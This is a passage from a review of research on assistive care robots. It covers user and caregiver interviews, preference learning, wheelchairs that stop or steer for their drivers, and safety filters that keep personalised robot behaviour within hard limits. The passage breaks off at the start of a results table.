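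Participants in these interviews disagreed less about speed. The nursing-home residents wanted an adjustable pace, which fits with a caregiver's wish for slow responses that would not overwhelm them. One of the Norwegians complained that EVE was very slow. But the researchers were asking about robots in general or about a short demonstration. They did not ask a user and a caregiver to agree on one speed for a risky task, such as feeding someone who may choke.

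**Stopping and correcting the robot.** Disabled people in the home interviews wanted to be in control of a robotic aid at all times and worried that fully autonomous robots might fail. One of the Norwegians wanted EVE to keep holding an object until he said "ok". A participant in the social dining study thought the disabled person should give the commands but an aide could correct the robot's mistakes, because the aide knows that person's history and wishes. Kashyap and colleagues therefore recommend a quick way to hand control to a caregiver.

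That participant was allowing an aide to interpret the user but not to overrule them. A caregiver who stops a robot because it misheard the user is carrying out the user's wishes. The interviews give much less guidance on stopping it because the user has asked for something unwise.

Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) feared job losses and wanted robots to support them without replacing them. Like users, they worried about privacy. They were particularly concerned about how to get informed consent from psychiatric patients.

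### People with cognitive impairments

Studies can easily leave out the people whose consent is hardest to get. *Designing socially assistive robots* (2025), a study about robots for people with dementia, drew on interviews with 14 informal carers, one professional carer, a care-center manager and one person with dementia. Sørensen and colleagues excluded anyone whose cognitive or language difficulties would make it hard to command the robot or answer questions. Residents in the Swiss nursing home gave their own views in a focus group, but a member of the care staff was present, which may have made it awkward for them to object to reports being sent to staff.

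| Study | Disabled or older participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Kashyap and colleagues | 6 | None, though one participant's caregiver was present |
| Sørensen and colleagues | 9 | None |
| Zhong and Schmiedel | 5 | 18 caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders |
| Savage and Curran | 10, including family carers | 15 students, academics and a cartoonist |
| *Designing socially assistive robots* | 1 | 16 carers and managers |

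People with dementia or learning disabilities can take part directly with the right support. Jayaraman and colleagues co-designed robots with people who had dementia. Savage and Curran, whose group was open to people with learning disabilities, prepared an Easy Read version of the United Nations convention on disability rights. Their cartoonist drew what members were trying to say and checked the drawings with the group.

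Relying on proxies is risky even when they mean well. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) argues that care teams tend to know too little about the range of disabilities and often base decisions on stigma, which critics call ableist paternalism. It recommends asking a broad range of residents directly, which could confirm or refute what others assume about them. Some proxies are still necessary, but they are probably more reliable on some subjects than others. For example, Morgan's partner can reliably describe how he asks for a bite, but she may be less reliable on whether he would mind being filmed.

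### How far to trust the interviews

The samples are small and unusual. Kashyap and colleagues spoke to six people in the United States, five of them women and five of them white, and did not interview caregivers. Eight of the nine Norwegians had spinal cord injuries, and all nine considered themselves more familiar with technology than average.

Both teams defend their small samples with "information power", the idea that a few participants can be enough if they know the subject well and have a lot to say about it. This is a fair defense of a study that aims to discover what people might want, since one participant is enough to show that somebody needs a robot to wait before letting go of a bottle. But it doesn't justify estimating how many disabled people worry about cameras from the seven out of nine participants who did.

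Self-selection is a more serious problem, because adding more volunteers of the same kind does not fix it. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that all their long-term partners were technology enthusiasts. Such people may work through a settings menu that would make others give up. The team argues that long partnerships have their own value, because partners get past the novelty of the robot and teach researchers things a short visit would miss. For example, researchers can learn that a person's voice is stronger on some days than others, which affects speech recognition. The team recommends combining a few deep partnerships with broader studies. That seems right, because one or two community researchers can't represent everyone, and even the two who worked on FEAST needed different fork settings.

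Another objection is that people are judging robots they have never used. The Norwegian study partly tests this, since seven of its nine participants had earlier watched videos of EVE in focus groups. After meeting the robot, participants named much the same useful tasks as the focus groups had, but their expectations of it rose considerably. So videos may be a reasonable way to find out which tasks matter to people, but less good for predicting how much they will expect from the finished product.

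However, a hidden operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled EVE throughout, so the participants had not met an autonomous robot. The operators had also practiced the tasks beforehand. Participants forgave EVE for freezing or dropping something, and three said they would accept mistakes as long as the robot corrected them. They might be less patient at home if the robot failed when no operator was in the next room and no assistant was due until morning.

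## Experiments on learning preferences and sharing control

In interviews, people describe what they want in words such as "not too fast", but a robot needs a specific speed. Researchers have tested several ways to turn such preferences into settings a robot can use. They have also let people try robots that do more or less of a task, to find out which parts people want to do themselves. Most of these experiments are small, and in some the participants only watched videos. But they can measure things that interviews can't, such as how long people take to tell a robot what they want, or how often a wheelchair hits a wall.

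### Ratings, comparisons and remarks

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from ratings, comparisons, corrections or spoken remarks. The simplest method is to ask the person whether the robot should move slowly, at medium speed or fast. This is quick, but people differ in what they mean by "slow" and "medium", and someone who has never seen the robot move has to guess what the words mean.

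Pairwise comparison avoids this problem. The user sees the robot behave in two ways and picks the better one, and software works out a ranking from many such choices. However, the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of options. With m options there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so five options make 10 pairs and 20 options make 190. A robot with three settings, each with three levels, has 27 combinations and therefore 351 pairs.

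If a user's choices are consistent, the software doesn't need to ask about every pair of options. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, so the software can skip that question. Eighteen options form 153 pairs, but a standard sorting procedure ranks them in at most 59 comparisons, and finding only the favorite takes 17.

But people's preferences are sometimes circular, so some methods ask about every pair and treat each answer separately. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compares its own method with one of these, called label ranking. It gives the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it could startle them. The user could still rank all four combinations consistently, so these preferences aren't circular,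 but they show why asking about speed and speech separately can go wrong.

Active preference learning reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. The software keeps an estimate of what the user values and asks about the pair whose answer should improve that estimate most. If someone has already rejected several close approaches, for example, asking them to compare two more would add little. Shankar and colleagues think even this demands too much of people with severe motor impairments, though they did not test it.

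Their alternative is to let users comment in their own words. A remark like "that scared me, it's too fast!" takes a few seconds. The software then has to work out which movement the user meant, how much slower it should be, and whether keeping a greater distance would have helped more.

### A test with ten people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues tried three methods of collecting preferences from ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of Stretch 3, an earlier model of Hello Robot's mobile manipulator, fetching objects in a kitchen and putting them down near the user. They gave their views on the robot's speed, how often it announced what it was doing, and how far it stayed from the user. One method was a questionnaire covering seven parts of the task, and another was label ranking. In the third, participants watched the task in phases and commented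 freely by speaking or typing, in responses of 4 to 226 words.

Label ranking required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 in 30 minutes, at which point the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Giving feedback in their own words took participants 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average, and they rated it less burdensome than the comparisons on every measure, including mental demand and frustration.

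The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Participants found it more mentally and physically demanding than free feedback, but on average they reported slightly less effort and frustration with it. The researchers attribute the lower effort and frustration to one person who gave the spoken feedback straight after the comparisons and was already worn out.

The experiment gives a good reason not to ask these users to make exhaustive comparisons, but the choice between talking and filling in a form is much closer. Shankar and colleagues argue that questionnaires don't scale, because someone has to write new questions for each new robot function. That matters for a robot with dozens of settings, but a form seems fine for a robot with three.

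The experiment also can't show which method produces better settings. Nobody finished the comparisons, so the researchers had no complete ranking to test against, and no robot carried out the resulting rules. Feedback on a video may differ from feedback on a robot driving up to one's wheelchair. The researchers cite evidence that the two kinds of feedback are similar for simple tasks, and they deliberately left out feeding and handing over objects.

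### From a remark to a rule

Shankar and colleagues used a large language model to turn the remarks into rules. They gave it the user's background (including diagnosis and mobility aids), a description of each phase of the task, the permitted values for each setting, and a transcript of the feedback. For each phase, the model sorted this information under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing how someone's abilities and circumstances affect daily life. It then wrote a default for each setting and any exceptions, with a reason for each. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay farther away when approaching from the side, because the user disliked having it in their personal space.

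Knowing why a user wants something is useful because two people can ask for the same thing for different reasons. One may want a slower robot because they can't move out of its way, and another because it frightens them. The second person may be happy with a faster robot after a few weeks.

The model next turned the rules for each setting into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a value. "Is the robot approaching the user?" might lead to "slow" for yes and "medium" for no. A robot that follows a fixed tree always does the same thing in the same situation, and a user or caregiver can read the tree to see what the robot will do.

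Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the software repeated the whole process ten times. A second language model, from a different company, scored the ten sets of trees and selected the best. It checked whether each question tested only one observable condition, whether "yes" and "no" led to separate branches, and whether every path ended in a permitted value. If none of the ten sets got a perfect score, the software stopped and requested a human review.

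The researchers tested this automated judge on 360 trees that they had deliberately damaged, and it scored about 97% of them correctly. But it checks only the logical form of the rules, and the researchers instructed it to ignore the clinical reasoning. A tree with well-formed questions would get full marks even if it sent the robot towards a frightened user at top speed. The researchers rely on limits built into the robot to prevent collisions.

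Three occupational therapists scored the model's reasoning and the rules on a five-point scale. Shankar and colleagues report that the therapists considered the final rules safe and faithful to what users had asked for. All three therapists' scores were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time for the reasoning and 90.0% of the time for the rules. These percentages measure agreement rather than approval, since the therapists would also have counted as agreeing if they had all disliked a rule.

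The therapists criticized the software for not reducing the robot's announcements as a user got used to it. They also wanted it to adjust some settings based on a diagnosis, before the user had said anything. Participants in the social dining workshops, by contrast, wanted a robot that learned their preferences without learning about their disabilities. A cautious default based on a diagnosis could protect someone who has trouble correcting the robot, but the user should be able to see and change that default.

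### Whether following preferences improves the help

In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested whether people like the help they get when a robot follows their preferences. The 30 participants were aged 20 to 39, and none were disabled. Robot arms brought an empty spoon to their mouths, put a shoe on their foot and helped them into a loose shirt. Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak. For the spoon task, they also chose how close the spoon should come. For the shoe and shirt tasks, they said how well they could move the foot or arm, and could pretend to be injured.

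Each person did every task twice. For two of the tasks, the robot followed their choices in one run and deliberately departed from them in the other. For the remaining task, it ignored their choices both times. Participants then said which run had used their preferences, or that they weren't sure. They were right 72% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. They were wrong most often about the task in which the robot had ignored their choices twice, because some people picked a run anyway.

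Feeding was the hardest task to judge, with 67% correct. Canal and colleagues had limited the robot to a narrower range of speeds near the face for safety, and they suspect this made the two runs harder to tell apart. If so, safety limits can restrict the robot so much that users don't notice it is following their preferences.

Participants also tended to agree that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. Their average agreement was 4.02 out of 5 for tasks in which it used them once and 3.27 for tasks in which it never did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question assumed that participants knew which run had used their preferences, and the alternative was a robot that did something other than what they had asked for. A fairer test would compare a personalized robot with one that has sensible default settings. It would also need disabled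 participants, who may be unable to get the food if a setting is badly chosen.

The robot sometimes acted against a preference even when it was meant to follow it. The planning software penalized such actions but could still choose them. For example, the robot might tell someone who had asked for silence that it would hold the spoon still instead of putting it in their mouth. That seems reasonable, but the user might see it as a fault.

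### How much of a meal people want to control

The same questions come up when a person and a robot divide a task. A person who directs every movement of a robot arm has full control, but the effort can be enormous. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had a robot arm with no autonomous functions, and he said it took him about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. With the experimenters' robot, a bite took a minute and a half on average.

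In a laboratory, this robot, a JACO arm like the one described earlier, fed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In the fully autonomous mode, the user chose a piece of fruit and the robot did the rest. In the low-autonomy mode, the robot still made the movements, but the user also chose the angles at which the fork pierced the fruit and reached the mouth, and when the robot should approach. Three other modes each automated one of these decisions. The researchers also staged some mistakes, such as a failed attempt to pick up the food, and the robot recovered on its second try.

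Participants agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than full autonomy, but they were still willing to use it. Automating only one decision did not make the work feel any easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for any of these versions, though the ratings slightly favoured the one with the least autonomy. Eight other people who watched videos of the robot online gave similar answers.

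Ten people are too few to show that users have no preference. The comparison also favored user control, because the researchers had set up the robot so that any angle a user chose would work. At home, a user could choose a bad angle, but in the experiment the only failures came in some of the trials where the robot decided.

Participants said they could tolerate a failed pick-up about 30% of the time and a failed delivery to the mouth about 25% of the time. Nobody noticed a deliberate extra five-second wait after they opened their mouth. People with the most severe limitations gave higher ratings for control, effort and willingness to use the robot every day, perhaps because they had more to gain. One participant suggested that the robot should work alone until something went wrong and then ask what to do. After later trials of the same university's feeding robot, Nanavati and colleagues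 likewise concluded that variable autonomy lets users get past unexpected problems.

Another participant wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, which he wanted to control himself. His preference conflicts with leaving speed to the manufacturer. In the first part of the study, all ten participants tried the robot at two speeds. They tended to feel safer with the fast speed when eating alone and with the slow speed when talking to a companion, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had a much clearer preference for how to give commands, favoring speech when alone and a screen in company.

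Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, showed one man with quadriplegia simulated videos of three ways to find the plate when he isn't sitting squarely at the table. He liked moving the arm roughly into place and letting the robot finish, and said he would use this 99% of the time. Fine positioning was hard for him, and a robot that searched by itself would need clear space around him. But if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over, he would rather find the plate himself. His answers suggest that people may take control back from a slow robot even when they'd prefer not to do the work, though he was only one person responding to videos.

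Users' sense of control may depend as much on who instructs a robot as on how much it does alone. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants rated how much in control they would feel of robots doing household tasks at four levels of autonomy. Their ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party had programmed or operated it. People still felt largely in control of an autonomous robot if they had programmed it themselves. This is encouraging for personalization, because a user who sets the rules in advance may not need to supervise every movement. But for risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control.

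That preference makes sense when the user is best able to notice a mistake, but less so when the user can't see an obstacle or has forgotten where they are going. Some powered wheelchairs are designed for users in these situations.

### Wheelchairs that stop for the driver

Many older people in care homes are too weak to push a manual wheelchair, yet staff won't let them have a powered one. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that about 65% of older residents in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments. Many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because these residents might hurt themselves or others. Some institutions test each driver instead, and people who fail have to wait for someone to push them.

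A powered chair that sometimes overrides the driver's commands could give these residents more freedom, since they would otherwise have no powered chair. But the same software mostly takes control away from people who already drive well.

Most trials with older people have used simple stopping systems. In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues fitted a wheelchair with a camera that measured the distance to objects in front. If an object was too close, the software stopped the chair and blocked movement towards it, leaving the driver to steer around it. The software also compared the chair's position with a map and gave spoken directions when the driver seemed lost.

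Six care-home residents aged 66 to 97 drove this chair through a maze of foam boards, eight times with the system and eight times without. All six had fewer collisions with it. Based on their averages, they had about 105 collisions in 48 runs without the system and 15 in 48 runs with it. Two people accounted for most of the improvement. One of them, a 97-year-old woman with severely impaired vision, went from 8 collisions per run to 1.4. Three others averaged half a collision or less per run without the system, and they didn't think they needed it. The spoken directions mainly helped people with poor short-term memory, who otherwise took longer routes.

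The maze was easier to drive through than a real corridor because the chair moved at no more than 0.25 meters per second, about a fifth of walking speed, and nobody stepped in front of it. But some drivers may have been careless because they could see that the walls were foam.

How and colleagues tested a similar system with much weaker results. Five people enrolled and two finished, each driving an obstacle course five times with the system and five times without. One driver made 10% of right turns without a collision when unaided and 100% with the system, but did slightly worse on left turns with it. The system didn't make either driver faster or prevent every collision, partly because the camera didn't cover the sides or back of the chair. Both drivers still found the course less demanding with the system.

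### What the drivers complained about

Users found being stopped confusing and annoying. One man in the NOAH trial complained that "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". A woman called the chair "regulated" with the system on and "responsive" with it off, but she appreciated being told why it had stopped. Stopping also slowed some runs.

The NOAH researchers also asked participants about a chair that would drive itself. The two who were most confused because of memory problems were the keenest to stay in control, and one of them said so emphatically. Three who weren't confused would have accepted a self-driving chair if it worked properly. Mitchell (2014), a computer scientist who worked on later trials, also notes in a talk that more anxious or confused participants wanted more direct control. With so few people, this may not hold generally, but it is a reason not to assume that the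 people who need the most help will want the chair to take over. A chair that moves by itself might further confuse someone who is already disoriented.

Wrong directions are especially dangerous for confused drivers. In the maze, the 97-year-old woman answered "no sense!" when the system directed her towards an obstacle that the camera had missed, and she correctly ignored the direction. But a further analysis in Viswanathan's *Evaluation of the Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) system* reports that people who were unsure of the route relied more on all directions, including wrong ones. They benefited most from correct directions but were also least likely to notice a mistake.

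### Choosing between stopping, steering and self-driving

*Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment in which residents compared three kinds of help. Ten people aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate cognitive impairment drove a mock intelligent wheelchair in three Canadian care homes. Five had previously been refused a powered wheelchair. A researcher standing nearby simulated the software with a second joystick.

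In the basic safety mode, the chair slowed down within 0.6 meters of an obstacle and stopped within 0.3 meters. With steering correction, it turned away from the obstacle and kept moving. In automatic mode, it drove itself, and the user could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher. Each person tried all three modes in five situations, including an elevator, a hallway and parking under a table, for a total of 45 trials. They then ranked the modes for each situation, giving 50 rankings.

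| Modes compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or basic safety | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Steering correction was the favorite, and its lead over each of the other modes was statistically significant. Basic safety came last, even though simply stopping the chair sounds like the least intrusive kind of help, but its gap from automatic could be due to chance. One man complained that basic safety did little except leave him to find a way around by trial and error. Steering correction interferes with the joystick more, but it keeps the driver moving in roughly the intended direction.

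Users differed a great deal in how much control they wanted. One woman wanted the chair to go where she told it "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone. Another would have used automatic mode all day because she was, in her words, lazy. A third often fell asleep in that mode and worried that she would forget how to drive. A man with Parkinson's disease preferred to drive himself and wanted automatic driving only when his symptoms left him no choice.

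People also disliked being helped with things they could do. The most experienced driver said the system made no difference and that he wouldn't use it. Viswanathan and colleagues thought he was probably right. Another man objected to spoken directions that conflicted with where he wanted to go. When the chair parked itself under a table, some participants shouted "stop!" or reached out to touch the table, although the chair was moving very slowly. But a woman who had previously failed an assessment for a powered chair said the system made her a better driver.

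The hidden operator avoided obstacles almost perfectly, so real software would probably annoy people more. The researchers did not offer an ordinary powered chair for comparison, because it would have been dangerous for some participants. The rankings therefore show which kind of override people preferred, but not whether they would have preferred to have none.

### Drivers who already manage without help

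In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) compared assisted driving with ordinary driving among 23 experienced wheelchair users with neurological conditions and no cognitive disorders. They chose good drivers for ethical reasons, so that nobody would lose control if the prototype failed. The prototype used sensors to slow the chair near obstacles and guide it around them, and users could interrupt this by letting go of the joystick.

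Leblong and colleagues tested a driving assistance system on three courses. On the hardest, 61% of participants had at least one collision without assistance, compared with 39% with it, and the average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65. Eleven people had fewer collisions with assistance, but five had more. Collisions did not differ significantly on the two easier courses. Drivers were about 3% slower with assistance on the hardest course, a statistically significant difference, although the researchers conclude in their summary that the system does not reduce speed. Satisfaction and mental workload did not change.

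Fewer collisions are worth a 3% delay. Still, these drivers already had chairs and could use them safely, so it would be hard to justify making them keep the system on. How and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which software and driver steered together. Everyone could finish the course that way, whereas some could not when the software only prevented collisions. However, the most cognitively able drivers may have resisted the assistance.

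None of this shows that care homes would give chairs to residents they now refuse. The closest evidence is a trial, also summarized by How and colleagues, of a chair with a soft skirt that stopped the chair when it touched something. Six older people with mild dementia each had twelve hours of training, and those who drove well enough could keep using the chair in their nursing home. One became more mobile and felt better. Another disliked the chair's slow speed and bulky appearance. The researchers judged the other four unsuitable for extended use, even with the skirt.

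## Mathematical methods that keep personal settings within safety limits

A robot that learns what its user wants also needs a way to refuse requests that would hurt someone. Shankar and colleagues relied on limits built into the robot for this, and FEAST rejects any request outside the ranges its makers set. Fixed ranges work for one setting at a time, but many dangers come from a combination of factors. A fork can safely move fast a meter from someone's face but not ten centimeters away, and a knife is more dangerous when it points at a person. Some newer methods therefore calculate what the safety limits allow in each situation and adapt the robot to the user only within those limits.

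These methods combine hard constraints, such as a minimum distance from the user's face, with soft ones, such as keeping the arm from blocking the television. The software relaxes soft constraints only when necessary.

### Choosing only among safe plans

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) treats personalization as a choice among plans that are already safe. All five researchers also worked on FEAST.

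When the user asks for a bite, their software sets up a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a list of things to decide and conditions that the decisions must meet. The things to decide are called variables. For a bite of food they include:

- where the plate and the drink stand on the table, and at what angle
- where the fork goes above the plate
- the angles of the arm's seven joints
- the dip (ketchup, barbecue sauce or none)
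- the "ready" signal (opening the mouth, pressing a button, or no signal, in which case the robot continues by itself)

Each condition depends on one or more variables and is either true or false. For example, the plate and the drink must not overlap, the fork must be above the plate, and the arm must be able to reach that position. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the conditions are true. The solver looks for a solution by randomly changing a few variables at a time until it finds one.

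There are usually many solutions, since the plate could stand a little further left or the arm could bend differently. An ordinary planner accepts any of them. Silver and colleagues add personal constraints to the existing ones, so the robot looks for a solution that is safe and that the user likes. The main attraction of this method is that a personal constraint can never make an unsafe plan acceptable, because adding constraints can only remove solutions.

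The personal constraints have the same form for everyone, but the robot learns their parameters for each user. One parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the user minds the arm blocking their view. The software simulates a position of the arm, scores how much of the view it blocks, and rejects the position if the score is above the user's threshold. For dips, the parameter is a short text in which a language model summarizes the user's earlier answers. The model then uses this summary to judge whether the user would enjoy a particular dip with the food on the plate.

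A robot that has learned how much the user minds a blocked view can find a new position for the plate when the table changes. Simply storing a plan that worked would be easier, but the plate position that suited the user last week may be impossible if a lamp is now in the way.

### Finding out what the user likes

A robot that always acts on its current estimate of what the user likes will learn very little. If it hands over a novel and the user is pleased, it may keep handing over the same one. Silver and colleagues therefore let the robot experiment when it has permission, by choosing the safe plan it is most uncertain about.

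They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the estimated probability that the user would accept a plan, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the chances are even, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when the robot is certain. Among the plans that meet all the programmer's constraints, the robot picks the one with the highest average entropy across its personal constraints. In one example, a user has enjoyed *1984*, so the robot already expects them to like *Fahrenheit 451*, another dystopian novel. Offering it would teach the robot little. The robot offers *The Double Helix* instead and learns that the user dislikes nonfiction, which also rules out *Cosmos*.

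When the researchers asked the language model whether a user would like something, it was nearly always very confident, even when it was wrong. They got more useful probabilities by asking for a rating from 0 to 10 and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one.

Offering a user a book they dislike does little harm. But in the same simulation, the robot also learned how far the user could reach, by offering books in different places and sometimes failing. Only the programmer's constraints limit the robot's experiments, so if the programmer treats a bodily limit as a personal setting to be learned, the robot will test that limit. For someone with a painful shoulder, it would be safer to measure their reach beforehand, as the SPARCS researchers did with Natalia's neck, and make it a hard constraint.

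A robot can also learn a user's preferences faster by measuring how long the user takes to choose between two options, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Li (2025) tested this in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, an MIT doctoral thesis, using simulations based on existing data about people's choices. Using response times reduced mistakes in identifying the favorite option by up to 55%. The method assumes that everything besides deciding, such as taking in the question, takes a fixed time. That may not hold for someone who finds a switch hard to press, since a tired hand could also slow the answer.

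### Tests in simulation, online and at a table

Silver and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. One robot cooked for a user with hidden preferences about the amount and temperature of two ingredients. Another dusted for a user who wanted only two of seven surfaces cleaned and complained if the robot started on the others. The third brought books to a user in bed. The researchers compared their method with a robot that never learned, one that always followed its current beliefs, one that explored without guidance, and one that switched between following its beliefs and exploring. Their method learned faster and satisfied users better in all three simulations.

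Silver and colleagues also tested a version of the cooking task in which there were often too few ingredients for the user's preferred meal. A robot that required the meal to match the user's preferences served one only 31% of the time. A robot that dropped the preferences when it found no solution always served a meal, but met the preferences only 21% of the time. They suggest that the robot tell the user about the problem and offer a meal that doesn't match their preferences. That seems right, since only the user knows whether they would rather have that meal than none.

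In another test, the simulated user's preferences changed from time to time. The robot did best when it erased its past learning exactly when each change happened, and kept getting worse if it never erased anything. At home, somebody would have to notice the change and tell the robot, which is hard when abilities decline gradually.

In an online study, 60 people aged 19 to 68 considered five meals, such as fries eaten alone or raw vegetables with a friend. Thirteen had some experience of being fed as adults. Before each meal, participants compared two proposals for the plate and arm positions, the dip, the ready signal and whether the robot should speak. One proposal came from the learning software and the other from a version that had no data about them. Participants then gave their own preferences, which the software used for the next meal. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred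 the personalized proposals, and the software got better at predicting their answers. Their tastes differed a lot, with 29 different sequences of answers on dips alone.

This test was easy to pass because the rival proposal ignored everything participants had said. A menu that remembered their last choice would have been harder to beat. The study was also online, so participants did not have to eat the resulting food.

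One participant ate with a real robot arm after completing the first four meals online. The robot moved the plate so that the arm would not block the person's view, and it chose ketchup. When the researchers added a drink, which was not in the earlier meals, the robot applied what it had learned about the view to the drink and moved the plate to make room. The demonstration shows that a learned constraint can carry over to a new object, but it involved only one person.

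This method doesn't suit preferences about speed well. A constraint is either met or not, but a preference for the arm to move as fast as is safe can be met to different degrees. Silver and colleagues suggest expressing such preferences as quantities to minimize. A safety filter has to combine several of these quantities, but they say it is unclear how to do so.

### Correcting movements as they happen

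A robot's plan can become unsafe within a second if the user leans forward. A safety filter works during the movement, altering the commands from the robot's other software only as much as needed to stay within the hard constraints. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built such a filter into E2-CARE, the system described in *Embodiment Meets Environment*.

E2-CARE keeps a map of the objects and people in the room and of the robot's parts, including any tool it is holding. It divides a task into skills, such as picking something up, and creates constraints for each skill. Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, a person or object, a quantity (distance, region, orientation or velocity), a rule such as "at least", and a number.

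Engineers write the hard constraints in advance. For a robot that cuts food, for example, these limit how far its joints can move and how close its parts can come to each other, and they keep it at least 0.1 (presumably meters) from any person. A large language model writes the soft constraints, using the task, the surroundings and the user's stated preferences. When the robot feeds someone who is watching television, these might keep it out of the space between the person and the screen and limit its speed to 0.1.

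The software turns each constraint into a barrier function, *h*, which is zero or more when the robot meets the constraint and negative when it breaks it. For a minimum distance of 0.10 meters, *h* is the current distance minus 0.10. The filter then enforces the condition

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a function that grows with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the robot starts on the safe side and always meets the condition, it never crosses the limit. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.

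To choose a movement, the filter solves a quadratic program, which means that it makes a sum of squares as small as possible under certain conditions. The sum is

‖u − u_cmd‖² + s₁² + s₂² + …

Here *u* is the set of joint speeds that the filter will send to the arm, and u_cmd is the set that the skill asked for. Each *s* is a "slack", the amount by which the filter lets one soft constraint slip. There are three conditions:

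- every hard constraint must meet the barrier condition in full
- every soft constraint must meet it except for its slack
- the result may differ from the original command by no more than a fixed amount

The filter solves this in about 0.15 milliseconds, so it can run continuously. E2-CARE takes about two seconds to write the soft constraints and does so only once per skill. A user who calls out "slower" halfway through a movement would therefore need another way to slow the arm.

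### One approach speed and two opinions

As a simplified example of how the filter handles a disagreement, suppose a robot arm is moving straight towards a user who is sitting still. The hard minimum distance is 0.10 meters, and α multiplies *h* by a gain of 1 per second. The barrier condition then limits the approach speed, in meters per second, to the distance in meters minus 0.10. The arm may approach at up to 0.20 meters per second when it is 0.30 meters away, and at up to 0.10 meters per second when it is 0.20 meters away.

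The user asks for 0.20 meters per second. A caregiver, who has seen the user startle, wants no more than 0.10 and has entered this as a soft constraint. At a distance of 0.30 meters, the hard limit allows the user's speed. For any speed *v* between the two wishes, the filter has to minimize

(v − 0.20)² + (v − 0.10)².

The first term penalizes departing from the user's command, and the second penalizes exceeding the caregiver's cap. Their sum is smallest at 0.15 meters per second, halfway between the command and the cap.

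| Distance from the user | Hard limit on speed | Speed the filter picks | Same, if it may change the command by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s | No solution |

The speed of 0.15 meters per second, which neither the user nor the caregiver asked for, results from giving both penalties the same weight, as the program in E2-CARE does. Weighting the caregiver's penalty nine times as heavily as the user's would give 0.11 meters per second, and the reverse would give 0.19. The engineer who chooses the weights therefore settles a disagreement between the user and the caregiver, possibly without knowing that they disagree.

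Equal weights aren't neutral either. If the language model wrote the caregiver's wish as two separate constraints, the speed would fall to about 0.13. The choice of units also matters, because the penalties for angle and distance constraints are added together. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians would multiply its penalty by more than 3,000.

At 0.20 meters or less, the weights have no effect because the hard limit is at or below the speed the caregiver wanted. The disagreement between the user and the caregiver therefore only affects what the arm does farther away. The gain determines the distance at which the weights stop having an effect. With a gain of 2, the hard limit at 0.20 meters would be 0.20 meters per second, and the weights would determine the speed there as well. The gain therefore affects how the approach feels to the user.

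The last column of the table shows a different problem. Limiting how far the filter may change the command keeps the robot close to what the skill was meant to do, but it can also leave no speed that satisfies every limit. At 0.15 meters, the arm may move at no more than 0.05 meters per second, while the limit on changes requires at least 0.10. Even stopping would break that limit, since it would change the command by 0.20. The robot then needs a fallback outside the program, such as an emergency stop. It would be better if the skill itself slowed down near the user, so that the filter rarely had to make a large correction.

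Under Silver and colleagues' method, by contrast, if the two speeds were both personal constraints, no plan could satisfy both, so the robot would fall back on a plan that used neither and could tell the user why. This is clumsier than compromising between the two speeds, but the user and the caregiver would find out that they disagree and could talk about it.

### How E2-CARE performed

Wu and colleagues tested E2-CARE in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which contained equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. They first gave the software a perfect map and compared its constraints with those that three people had written for the same scenes. Depending on the task, the software found 89% to 95% of the human-written constraints, and 86% to 91% of its own constraints were valid.

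They then measured how much of the time the robot met all of its constraints at once.

| Simulated task | E2-CARE | E2-CARE with perfect perception | Fixed skills without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
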